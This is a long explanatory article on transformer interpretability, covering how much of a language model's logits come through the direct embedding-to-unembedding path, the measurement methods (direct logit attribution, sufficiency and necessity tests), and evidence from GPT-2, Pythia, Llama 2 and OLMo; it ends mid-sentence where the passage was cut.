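# How much of a language model's output flows through the direct embedding-to-unembedding path

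## What the direct path is and how its share can be measured

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer turns the current token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer in a stack then adds something to this vector. The model computes its scores from the final sum. Because the layers only add, the starting vector is still part of that sum, so it reaches the scores without passing through any layer. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained models call this route the direct path.

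The direct path is relevant to where models store what they have memorized. A model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" might need only a table linking one token to the next, or it might need many layers of computation. The difference affects which weights to change when correcting a fact in a trained model or removing dangerous knowledge from it. The share of the output that travels along the direct path can be measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same model and the same sentence.

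### How a transformer makes one prediction

Suppose the text so far is "President Barack". A tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, W_E, a table with one learned vector per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) equivalently describes the lookup as multiplying W_E by a list of zeros with a single 1 in the token's place. The vector for "Barack" has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that the model keeps at each position in the text.

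Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, a head at "Barack" can bring in the information that "President" came before. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each part takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and adds its result to the original stream.

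After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more, scaling the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. The product is a list of logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. If the logit of "Obama" exceeds that of another token by 2, "Obama" is about seven times as probable as that token.

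### Splitting the logits into terms

Let e be the embedding of the current token, a_i the output of the i-th attention head and m_l the output of the MLP in layer l. The final state of the residual stream at this position is

x = e + Σ a_i + Σ m_l

Matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Leaving the last normalization aside for a moment, the logits are therefore

W_U x = W_U e + Σ W_U a_i + Σ W_U m_l

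with one term for each component of the model. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, derive the split for the logit of a single token and extend it to the difference between two tokens, which shows why the model preferred one to the other.

The normalization complicates matters. A common version divides the vector by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, γ. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division amounts to a fixed linear step (plus a constant), which one can fold into W_U. The division is different, because ρ depends on all the terms at once. The usual way round this is to run the model, record the value of ρ that occurred and treat it as a constant. For two tokens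 y and y′, with u_y and u_y′ their rows in W_U, this gives

logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ, where w = γ ⊙ (u_y − u_y′)

and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Researchers call the procedure direct logit attribution. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, prove the equation as an identity and use it to check their recordings. In the models Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the recorded contributions added up to the true difference with a mean error of 0.045 and 0.048 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and so of a logit).

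An exact breakdown of a logit does not show the causal effect of each component, because removing a component would also change ρ and therefore the size of every other term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures the resulting discrepancy for each attention head in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). It compares the head's attributed contribution with its direct effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final state and the normalization is recomputed. The two differed, on average, by 49% of the typical size of the direct effect. After the model was fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the gap fell to zero.

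*READ* (2026), which studies a video classifier, gives a geometric reason why additive attribution can mislead. After normalization, the logits depend on the residual stream's direction but not its length, so a component that only lengthens the stream changes no logit. Additive attribution still assigns it a contribution. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared an additive readout with direct effects for neurons in one MLP and found the same pattern in both, but different magnitudes. Additive attribution can thus be a fair guide to which components push towards an answer but a poor way to measure their percentage shares.

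### The direct path as a table of token pairs

The embedding's term in the sum is W_U e. Since e is a column of W_E, the product W_U W_E contains the direct path's contribution for every input token. This product is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. The entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is the amount that "Barack" adds to the logit of "Obama", before the division by ρ. The entries cannot all vary independently, because W_U and W_E share a dimension, the width of the residual stream, that is far smaller than the vocabulary.

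Only attention heads move information between positions, and the direct path passes through none of them, so its term depends only on the current token. At the token "York", it favours the same continuations whether the text before it was "New" or "the Duke of". It can only adjust bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, whose logits are simply W_U W_E applied to the current token. At best, such a model can approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token.

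In a model with layers, the table need not match those frequencies, because other routes also predict part of what follows a given token and training adjusts all the routes together. Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as supplying what the other routes leave out, often pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that no general rule of grammar would produce.

Context changes the size of the direct term through ρ, but not the order in which the term ranks continuations. GPT-2-type models add a learned position vector to the token's embedding, so their direct path also contains a position term. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Apart from adjustments in the final normalization, this makes the table symmetric: "Obama" must raise the logit of "Barack" as much as "Barack" raises that of "Obama", although English uses only the order "Barack Obama". Sharing the matrix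 also tends to make each token raise its own logit, which is rarely a good prediction, so the model's layers have to correct for it. *Representational Capacity* (2026) examined models with two separate matrices and found that a token's embedding and unembedding vectors were largely orthogonal, so the direct path in these models does little to make a token repeat itself. This result covers only the diagonal of the table, and entries for other pairs may still be large.

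### Claims that are easy to confuse

The direct path can only make bigram predictions, but other parts of the model can make them too. For example, the first MLP also receives the embedding of "Barack" and can add a vector that raises the logit for "Obama". *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) looked for such contributions in small models with a simplified type of MLP whose weights are easier to interpret. It found that the MLP contributed to bigrams, although the clearest ones were generally in the embeddings.

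A shallow path runs through one or a few early components and no later layer. Distinguishing it from the direct path matters because, in some models, much of the processing that identifies the token happens in the first MLP. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, defines an "effective embedding" as the output of the first MLP when it receives the token's embedding, and treats this vector as what later layers use to recognize the token. An answer that goes straight from the effective embedding to the unembedding needs very little depth, but it is not part of W_U W_E, and subtracting the embedding at the end of the model would not remove it. Evidence that a model retrieves information early is therefore not enough to show that the information came through the direct path.

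The claim that the answer can be read at an early layer is weaker still. The logit lens gets such a reading by applying the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate state. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes it from direct logit attribution, which isolates what one component wrote. A correct reading after layer 5 shows that the embedding and the first five layers' outputs together point towards the answer. It does not identify which term is responsible, and later layers may cancel that early signal and write the same answer again by another route. The lens and the direct path coincide only before the first layer, where the residual stream contains only the embedding.

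### Four ways to measure the contribution

The **additive share** is the direct path's contribution to the logit difference between the answer and a rival token, divided by the total difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the difference is a better basis than a single logit because a single logit has an arbitrary zero point. However, the share depends on which rival is chosen. The direct path may contribute a lot to the difference between "Obama" and "the" but little to the difference between "Obama" and another surname.

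The share is also credited to whichever component wrote to the stream last before the readout, even if the information came from elsewhere. Gao and Gao had models classify sentences from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the correct label led by 0.68 nats, of which the heads in the last six layers wrote +0.66, the heads in layers 21 to 29 wrote +0.14 and the late MLPs wrote −0.11. But the heads in layers 21 to 29 fetched the label from the examples. In a related test, Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty such heads from a prompt with the opposite answer and inserted them into the original run. This alone produced 60% of the change between the two prompts.

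*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits an attention head's effect on the logits into a direct part and an indirect part, which consists of everything later components compute once the head's output is in the residual stream. The embedding's effect can be split the same way, and because every layer comes after it, its indirect part includes the work of every layer. A prediction can therefore depend heavily on the current token even when the direct share is small.

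A sufficiency test switches off every layer, applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the embedding alone, and compares the resulting prediction with the real next token or the full model's output. This shows what the direct path could predict by itself. It can overstate the path's effect in the running model, because the normalization divides the embedding by its own root mean square instead of the full stream's. For example, if the layers normally make the final stream ten times as large as the embedding, a preference of 0.2 nats that the direct path contributes in the full model becomes 2 nats in isolation, which raises the odds from about 1.2:1 to about 7:1.

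**Necessity.** Leave all layers on, subtract the embedding from the final state, and only then normalize and unembed. The loss is

W_U Norm(x) − W_U Norm(x − e)

which is the direct effect that Baroni and colleagues computed for heads, with e in place of the head's output. By this stage every layer has already used the embedding, so the subtraction closes the direct route and no other. Deleting the embedding at the input would be a far more destructive experiment, since the layers would no longer know which token they were processing. Subtraction does have a defect, in that it also removes whatever all embeddings have in common. One can put the average embedding in place of the token's own, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros for such interventions.

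Redundancy can make the measured loss small even when the direct path carries information. If the first MLP also raises "Obama", the model still predicts it after the direct path is subtracted. Normalization also compensates for removed components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined attention heads on the tokens where each had its largest direct effect, and found that the change in normalization scale alone made up for around 30% of a removed head's effect, averaged across many layers.

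Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to stress that sufficiency and necessity do not imply one another. If either of two components can produce an output, as in an OR gate, each is sufficient, and removing just one changes nothing. In an AND gate, the output requires both components, so each is necessary but restoring one alone has no effect. The direct path and the first MLP could be related in either way for a given pair of tokens. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers often confuse sufficiency with necessity when they interpret experiments. They change a set of components, see the behaviour change and report that they have found the mechanism, although other routes might have had the same effect.

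One way to measure the direct path's share is to train a linear map that takes the embedding as input and predicts the model's final state or the next token. The tuned lens applies the same idea to each layer of a model. A trained map can find information that W_U misses because the model's early and late stages encode it differently, and the orthogonal vectors in *Representational Capacity* suggest that this is a real concern. But part of the map's success comes from its own training on data, which is not part of the model's computation. The map also receives only one token, so it cannot predict the next token better than the best possible bigram predictor, however well the full model predicts it.

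Such maps can also be used to check direct readouts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks attention heads by how strongly their outputs point towards the answer's row in W_U. The ranking relies on what the paper calls a direct-path assumption, that a head's output reaches the end of the model more or less unaltered. This assumption is more accurate for heads near the output. The paper repeats the analysis of Gemma-3-27B with a tuned-lens correction, and the high-scoring heads remain in the late layers.

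### Why the share can exceed 100%

An invented example shows what happens to a percentage when contributions have different signs. Let the direct path add +2 to the difference between the right token and its rival, and let three layers add +3, +1 and −4. The total is +2. The direct share is 2 divided by 2, or 100%, even though every layer was active and two of them favoured the right token. Without the last layer's term the total is +6 and the direct share is 33%. The direct path wrote exactly the same amount in both cases. Other values for the last layer give stranger results:

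| Last layer's term | Total difference | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 33% |
| −4 | +2 | 100% |
| −5.5 | +0.5 | 400% |
| −7 | −1 | −200% |

Opposing contributions of this kind are common in real models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid the model to use a certain word and found that, in the last layers, attention lowered the word's logit while the MLPs raised it. The same arithmetic problem arose in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, which expressed effects as fractions of a head's direct effect and reports that the fractions were often too extreme to be useful.

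The direct path's contribution can instead be divided by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, but the resulting share depends on how finely the model is divided. In the example, the absolute values sum to 10, so the direct path's share is 20%. If the layers contributing +3 and −4 are treated as a single block, that block contributes −1, the sum falls to 4 and the direct share rises to 50%. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a real case of such cancellation within a single layer. Ordinary attribution gave the final layer +0.7 logits, while a breakdown into smaller features found +3.5 from one group of them and offsetting contributions from others.

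The signs also don't show why a term is negative. The last layer may be responding to evidence for the rival, or half of its −4 may be a copy of the embedding with the sign reversed. In the second case, the layer has removed the direct path's +2 from the stream, and the path has no net effect left. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads doing this to an earlier head in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in one layer wrote roughly the reverse of what a head in the first layer had written, removing about 61% of its apparent contribution to the logits. They then chose prompts on which attribution gave the early head a large role. For the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head seemed to favour "bottom". When they fed that head unrelated text, its attributed contribution stayed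 the same, so it could not have been drawing on the sentence. They demonstrated this for one head in one small model, and one would have to test each model to find out whether its later layers erase the embedding in the same way.

The other measures do not settle the question for this example either. With the scale held fixed, the direct path alone gives +2, the same as the full model's preference, which suggests that the layers are unnecessary. Subtracting the direct path leaves 0, a tie, which suggests that the path is necessary. But removing the layer that wrote +3 leaves −1 and makes the model choose the wrong token, so that layer is necessary too. These four numbers do not determine what a learned map could extract from the embedding.

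Keeping half of the helpful components and none of the harmful, or negative, ones may appear to recover more than the whole behaviour, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved. One proposal they discuss is to compare complete output distributions, which counts a deviation in either direction as an error but also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour under study. A simpler precaution, which doesn't require dividing by a total, is to report the intervention together with the change it caused in logits or in average surprisal (the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next).

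## GPT-2 and Pythia with every layer switched off

Training a model that has no other path, such as the zero-layer transformer Elhage and colleagues started from, is one way to see what the direct path can do by itself. They note a parallel observation by Levy and Goldberg in 2014 that many early word embeddings amount to a factorized table of log-likelihoods. Despite its name, the unembedding W_U should not undo the embedding W_E, because a zero-layer model has to predict "Obama" after "Barack", and an unembedding that inverted the embedding would return "Barack".

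Most of the evidence on how well the direct path predicts bigrams in models with layers comes from GPT-2 and from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from many points in training.

### From no layers to two

Elhage and colleagues next added one layer of attention heads, without an MLP. Such a model is a product of three stages (embed, attend, unembed), and multiplying it out gives

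T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The factor to the left of each ⊗ describes movement between positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position. A^h is the attention pattern of head h, which sets how much information each position receives from itself and from each earlier position. W_OV^h is the matrix the head applies to that information, and Id means that nothing moves. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion because it turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output. The direct path is the term that made up the whole zero-layer model.

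Each head term links three tokens. At "in", a head can attend to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", and at "at" the same head can raise "bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so a head that helps with both phrases also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in one-layer models. The direct path can offset some of them by lowering "bay" after "in", but it then does so after every "in", whatever came earlier. The best values for the direct path's entries therefore depend on what the heads already get right and wrong.

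Elhage and colleagues do not measure how much of this remainder consists of pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". In one of the one-layer models, ten of the twelve heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they could plausibly recur. This presumably left much of the ordinary bigram prediction to the direct path.

With two attention layers, the expansion gains terms for routes that pass through a head in each layer. Twelve heads per layer, the usual number in these models, give 144 combinations, and even if each is negligible their sum may not be. Elhage and colleagues devised a procedure to measure them as a group:

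1. Run the model and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss, which is the average surprisal.
3. Run it a third time with the saved patterns, and add to the stream the outputs saved in step 2. Save the heads' new outputs and record the loss.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run.

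In step 2, only the embedding reaches the unembedding, so the recorded loss is for the direct path alone. The heads in that run read only embeddings, so step 3 adds the routes that pass through exactly one head. Each later run adds routes through one more head, and the drop in loss from the previous run is the marginal effect of the newly added routes. In the two-layer model, routes through two heads had a small effect, and single heads in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. Elhage and colleagues concluded that efforts to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads.

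The direct path is measured first, so it gets credit for any bigram that a head could also have supplied. In step 3, each second-layer head uses the attention pattern saved from the full model, which first-layer heads helped to determine. Elhage and colleagues say explicitly that the procedure does not measure this kind of interaction between heads. They later found a bug that affected one of their diagrams but not the loss measurements. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads than they had first reported.

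These models have no MLPs, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia have one in every layer, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. An MLP is nonlinear, so it cannot be expanded into a sum of fixed routes. Step 2 still applies to any transformer because it is a sufficiency test that uses the embedding alone to make predictions.

### What fits into 768 dimensions

GPT-2's width and its shared embedding matrix both limit how good that prediction can be. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of width 768. Its direct-path table therefore has rank at most 768, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 rows. The same matrix is used for embedding and unembedding, so 38.6 million numbers determine the whole table, about one for every 65 entries. The practical limit may be tighter, because Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embedding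 and unembedding vectors lie mostly in a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers.

A low rank constrains the full list of scores far more than it constrains which token scores highest. Suppose the unembedding vectors of all tokens lie at different points on a circle centered at the origin, and each input token's embedding equals the unembedding vector of the token that should follow it. In exact arithmetic, every input then gives its highest score to the right successor, although the table of scores has rank 2. But the next-highest scores go to whatever tokens happen to lie nearby on the circle, whether or not they are plausible successors.

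*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a similar problem in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. It has no normalization, so its logits split exactly into a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. For the token "IN", the largest entry in the direct-path table belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If each entry were trained independently, nothing would make this one so large. It is large because so many token pairs have to share 256 dimensions, and it increases the loss whenever it changes the output.

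In the example word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", even though no path ranks "E" first. The direct path, which here includes a position vector, scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high. Each path's percentage share of the logit for "E" would not show that each path alone predicts the wrong token.

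To separate useful entries from accidental ones, the paper estimates how much each changes the output probabilities. For an entry that adds w to the logit of a token with probability p, the estimate is ½w²p(1 − p), averaged over the training text. A large entry therefore does almost nothing if the other paths have made its token very improbable. By this measure, "utions" has about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest entries for "IN", and "T" and "E" now rank first. Raw size is sometimes a good guide to an entry's effect, as the paper finds for a component that responds to Chinese text, but it is unreliable. This is a reason to be cautious about word pairs read directly from the weights of larger models such as Llama 2.

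GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which imposes a different limit. The score of token b after token a is the dot product of their embeddings, e_a · e_b, and the score of a after itself is |e_a|². Since e_a · e_b never exceeds |e_a||e_b|, b can outscore a only if its vector is longer. The top prediction after the token with the longest vector is therefore always that same token. Two tokens also can't be each other's top prediction, so the table cannot rank both "well" first after "as" and "as" first after "well", though "as well as" contains both pairs. The position vectors and the adjustments in the final normalization loosen these rules somewhat.

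*Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a worked example with GPT-2 Small, multiplies token embeddings by the shared matrix and lists the ten highest-scoring tokens for each. The list for "her" begins with "her", "hers" and "herself", the list for "Aunt" with "Aunt", "niece" and "grandmother", and the list for "is" with "is", "has" and "was". These words resemble the input in meaning or function and would rarely come next. "Wonderland", third on the list for "Alice", is also an associated word rather than a likely next one, because "in" normally comes between the two. It drops out of the top ten when the demo adds the position vector, as the real model does.

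So the direct path's top choice in GPT-2 Small is usually a poor prediction. The rest of the table could still be useful, because a model might learn to cancel each token's high score for itself and keep the smaller differences among the other tokens' scores.

### Agreement with true bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025) ran the test on trained models in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They looked for the smallest set of weights that lets a model predict the next token as a true bigram table would, and one of their comparisons used no layer weights.

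They froze the model and attached an adjustable number m to each weight in the attention heads and MLPs. A sigmoid function converts m into a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight. The sigmoid becomes steeper at every step of the search, so the mask values drift towards 0 or 1 and end as a list of weights to keep. The search minimizes

CrossEntropy(P, masked model) + λ‖M‖₁ / |M|

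where P is the bigram distribution for the current token, M the set of mask values and |M| their number. The first term measures disagreement with bigrams. The second is a charge on the weights kept, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask does not cover the embedding, the unembedding or the normalization, and an empty subnetwork therefore leaves the direct path in place.

Chang and Bergen then ran both the reduced and the full models on English web text, computed each model's surprisal at every token, and correlated these surprisals with those from true bigram probabilities. One of the models is a copy of GPT-2 Small that Chang and colleagues had retrained to get checkpoints.

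| What remains of the model | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 Small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Subnetwork of a wholly random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

With every layer off, the predictions of two of the models agree moderately with bigram predictions, and those of Pythia 160M agree poorly. Chang and Bergen conclude that the trained embeddings do not recreate the bigram table of a zero-layer transformer. This is compatible with what Elhage and colleagues expected, which was that in models with layers the direct path would hold at most a remainder of the bigram statistics.

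The correlations measure agreement with bigrams, not the share of the full model's output that comes from the direct path. In the retrained GPT-2, the embeddings alone and the full model have the same correlation with bigrams, 0.680, and in Pythia 1B the two correlations differ by only 0.004. These similar correlations don't imply that the layers do nothing, because two predictors can agree equally well with bigrams and still have little in common. The full model departs from bigrams because it uses the context and so predicts better, while the embeddings depart from them because they are poor at predicting bigrams.

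Correlation is also a lenient measure. It does not change if every surprisal doubles, so it does not measure how good a prediction is in nats. Rare tokens have a high surprisal under almost any sensible predictor, so a model that used only token frequencies, and ignored the current token, would still get a positive correlation. This may help explain why GPT-2, whose shared embedding and unembedding matrix tends to return the input token, scores much higher than Pythia 160M. Chang and Bergen preferred correlations because they are easier to compare between models, and report that cross-entropy produced similar patterns.

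The third row of the table shows that layers with random weights can supply nearly everything the embeddings lack, provided the embeddings come from a trained model. This is partly because the embeddings contain much more information about the next token than W_U extracts from them directly. A learned linear map between the two matrices raises the correlation above 0.9 in Pythia 1B and the retrained GPT-2. But the search also has hundreds of millions of random weights to choose from in the larger model, and choosing which to keep is itself a form of training. A high correlation therefore cannot show that the trained model uses the selected weights to predict bigrams. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their search might be too strong a probe and rely on further tests to show that the weights matter.

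The subnetworks in the table are also large. Without a penalty on size, the search typically kept about half the weights, because nothing led it to discard those that made little difference. When Chang and Bergen added the penalty, much smaller subnetworks did almost as well. Agreement with bigrams levelled off at roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those in the layers, gave a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 Large, 0.10% gave 0.946. The text that such a subnetwork generates is plausible from one word to the next but makes no sense as a whole, as one would expect from bigrams. For example, GPT-2 Large's subnetwork continued a sentence with "the best way to be the best to the same time".

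### The first MLP's contribution

In every model and checkpoint that Chang and Bergen examined, the first MLP contains more of the bigram subnetwork than any other component. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, MLPs hold 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers hold 17.9%. The attention share consists of 11.6% in the matrices that determine what a head copies and 6.3% in those that determine where it attends. The smaller share for the latter is as expected, since a bigram prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens. Bigram predictions in these subnetworks therefore rely mainly on a shallow path through the first MLP, and the direct path contributes weakly.

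However, the search also favours the first MLP in a randomly initialized model, which has learned nothing. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients, which would affect both the original training and the search for a mask. The location may reflect a general tendency of transformers under this training objective, so it is weaker evidence about what any particular model has stored there.

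Chang and Bergen used a separate method, which requires no mask, to measure how much the first layer changes the embedding. They recorded the residual stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps, one from that state back to the original embedding and one forward to the final state. They measured only how much each map rotates the space, not how much it stretches it, by taking the median angle of the map's complex eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Large, the median rotation from the raw embedding to the final state is 70.5 degrees. After one layer, the stream is closer by this measure to the final state (46.3 degrees) than to the original embedding (56.2 degrees).

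The bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn. In the one from Pythia 160M, the first layer reduces the rotation to the final state from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees, while a random subnetwork of the same size and layout has a much smaller effect. The subnetwork from Pythia 1B reproduces the turn less closely. The turn helps explain why the direct path performs so badly alone, since W_U is fitted to vectors in the form the layers output, and the embedding has a different form.

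To test whether the small bigram subnetwork was necessary, Chang and Bergen removed it from the full model. They compared the effect with that of removing an "optimal" subnetwork, which a similar search had selected to preserve the full model's predictions. The bigram subnetwork was slightly smaller, but removing it increased the loss by a similar amount and sometimes by more. Removing the same number of random weights from the same places had almost no effect. All of these tests left the embedding and unembedding in place. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 Large produced only line breaks, even though it still had its whole direct path and 99.9% of its layer weights.

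The model evidently needs these weights, though perhaps for other things besides bigrams. Many of them are in the first MLP, and since every later layer receives that MLP's output, damage there affects them all, as it does when researchers remove whole early layers. The optimal subnetworks offer some support for the bigram interpretation. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork also belongs to the optimal one, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance. As optimal subnetworks become smaller, their surprisals resemble those of bigrams more than those of the model they were meant to preserve. With few weights available, bigrams seem to be an efficient way to reduce the loss. However, Chang and Bergen do not claim that an intact model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

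### Bigrams come early in training

Chang and Bergen had earlier found that models go through a phase of predicting bigrams. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), they trained four language models from scratch, including one with GPT-2's architecture, and compared the models' predictions during training with simple statistics of the text. The predictions first approached the overall frequencies of tokens, then moved towards bigram probabilities, and then moved away again as the models learned to use more context.

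Chang and Bergen saw no architectural reason for a transformer to pass through a bigram phase, since it receives word order only through position vectors. The direct path may be such a reason for GPT-2, because the current token's embedding is already in the residual stream where the model makes its prediction, whereas using any other token requires an attention head that has learned to attend to it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT went through the same phase. BERT predicts a hidden word from its neighbours on both sides, so it needs attention even to use the adjacent words.

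For a simplified transformer, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive the order of learning mathematically. Their model has attention but no MLPs, and starts from very small weights. After s training steps at learning rate η, its output matrix is approximately

W_O ≈ sη B, where B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is the probability that the next token after i is j, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. B is a table of bigram statistics in which common tokens have the largest entries. In this model, each token enters as a one-hot vector, so W_O alone makes up the direct path. The leading terms of the other weights contain higher powers of the learning rate η, with η² for the matrices that determine what the heads write and η⁴ for those that determine which tokens they attend to. Early in training,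 the direct path therefore learns bigrams while attention has hardly begun to develop.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model with a 3,000-word vocabulary on short stories to check the formulas. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between W_O and the predicted matrix stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 for every type of weight matrix after 100 passes, and the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

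The residual stream in this model is as wide as the vocabulary, so the model does not have GPT-2's rank limit. Im and colleagues also compared attention weights and layer outputs in checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B with related statistics of the text. The match was strong early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. They did not track W_U W_E itself, so it is unknown whether Pythia's direct path starts out as a good bigram table and later stops being one.

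The bigram subnetworks suggest how such a change might happen. Chang and Bergen report that subnetworks in Pythia 1B matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model's own agreement with bigrams had peaked. At that point, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949. At the last checkpoint, step 143,000, a subnetwork of the same size still reached 0.919, so bigram knowledge can persist in a model long after its predictions have become more sophisticated. The subnetwork also spread to more layers and included more attention weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the bigram weights for finer predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to isolate.

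### The embedding's weight at the readout

In the complete model, the residual stream tends to get longer as the layers add to it. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, its length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or by a factor of nearly 5 (1.045³⁶) over those 36 layers. If the embedding stays in the stream unchanged, its length relative to the whole falls to about a fifth of its value at layer 5. The final normalization then shrinks the direct path's contribution to any logit difference in the same proportion. A contribution of 2 nats at the scale of layer 5 would be about 0.4 nats at the scale of layer 41.

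A likely reason for the growth is that each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream. To erase something, a layer has to write its exact negative, but normalization removes the information about scale that it needs to do this. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier and makes the old information matter less. The growth is faster than exponential in GPT-2 Small, but in some models from EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, the stream becomes shorter over part of the network.

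The embedding's share of the length does not decide its share of a decision. Much of what the layers add may raise all the plausible tokens equally, so even a short embedding could determine which of two close candidates scores higher. But layers may also erase part of the embedding, though this is difficult. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and appear to write a reversed copy of what they read. Both could do this, much as the heads that Janiak and colleagues studied deleted an earlier head's output.

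No published experiment on GPT-2 or Pythia appears to have tested whether the direct path is necessary by removing the embedding only from the final state. The tests with an empty subnetwork show what the direct path can predict alone, and the ablations remove weights from the layers while leaving the direct path intact. An experiment at the final readout would have to report results for individual pairs of tokens, because the direct path may matter mainly for pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which are rare enough in ordinary text that an average over all tokens could hide the effect.

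## Word pairs read from the weights of Llama 2 and OLMo

Elhage and colleagues could expand a model completely into paths only if it had no MLPs. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend the expansion to full-sized models, but with an error term. They use it to read tables of word pairs from Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models, without running any text through them. From one table, they conclude that chat tuning masked Llama 2's toxic knowledge rather than erasing it. This matters for unlearning because a model could then behave well while the unwanted associations remained in its weights.

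### Why L linear blocks give 2^L paths

Call each attention layer and each MLP a block. Suppose that every block were linear, so that block l multiplied the residual stream by a matrix A_l and added the result. Without normalization, a model with two blocks would be

W_U (I + A_2)(I + A_1) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U A_1 W_E + W_U A_2 W_E + W_U A_2 A_1 W_E

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the stream as it is. Each term on the right is a path from input to output, and the first is the direct path. Another block doubles the number of terms, since every existing path can either pass through it or skip it. L blocks therefore give 2^L paths, and their sum is exact. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B each have 32 layers with two blocks apiece, which would make 2^64 paths, or about 18 billion billion. The direct path is only one of these, but its share could still be large, because a single term can outweigh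 all the others.

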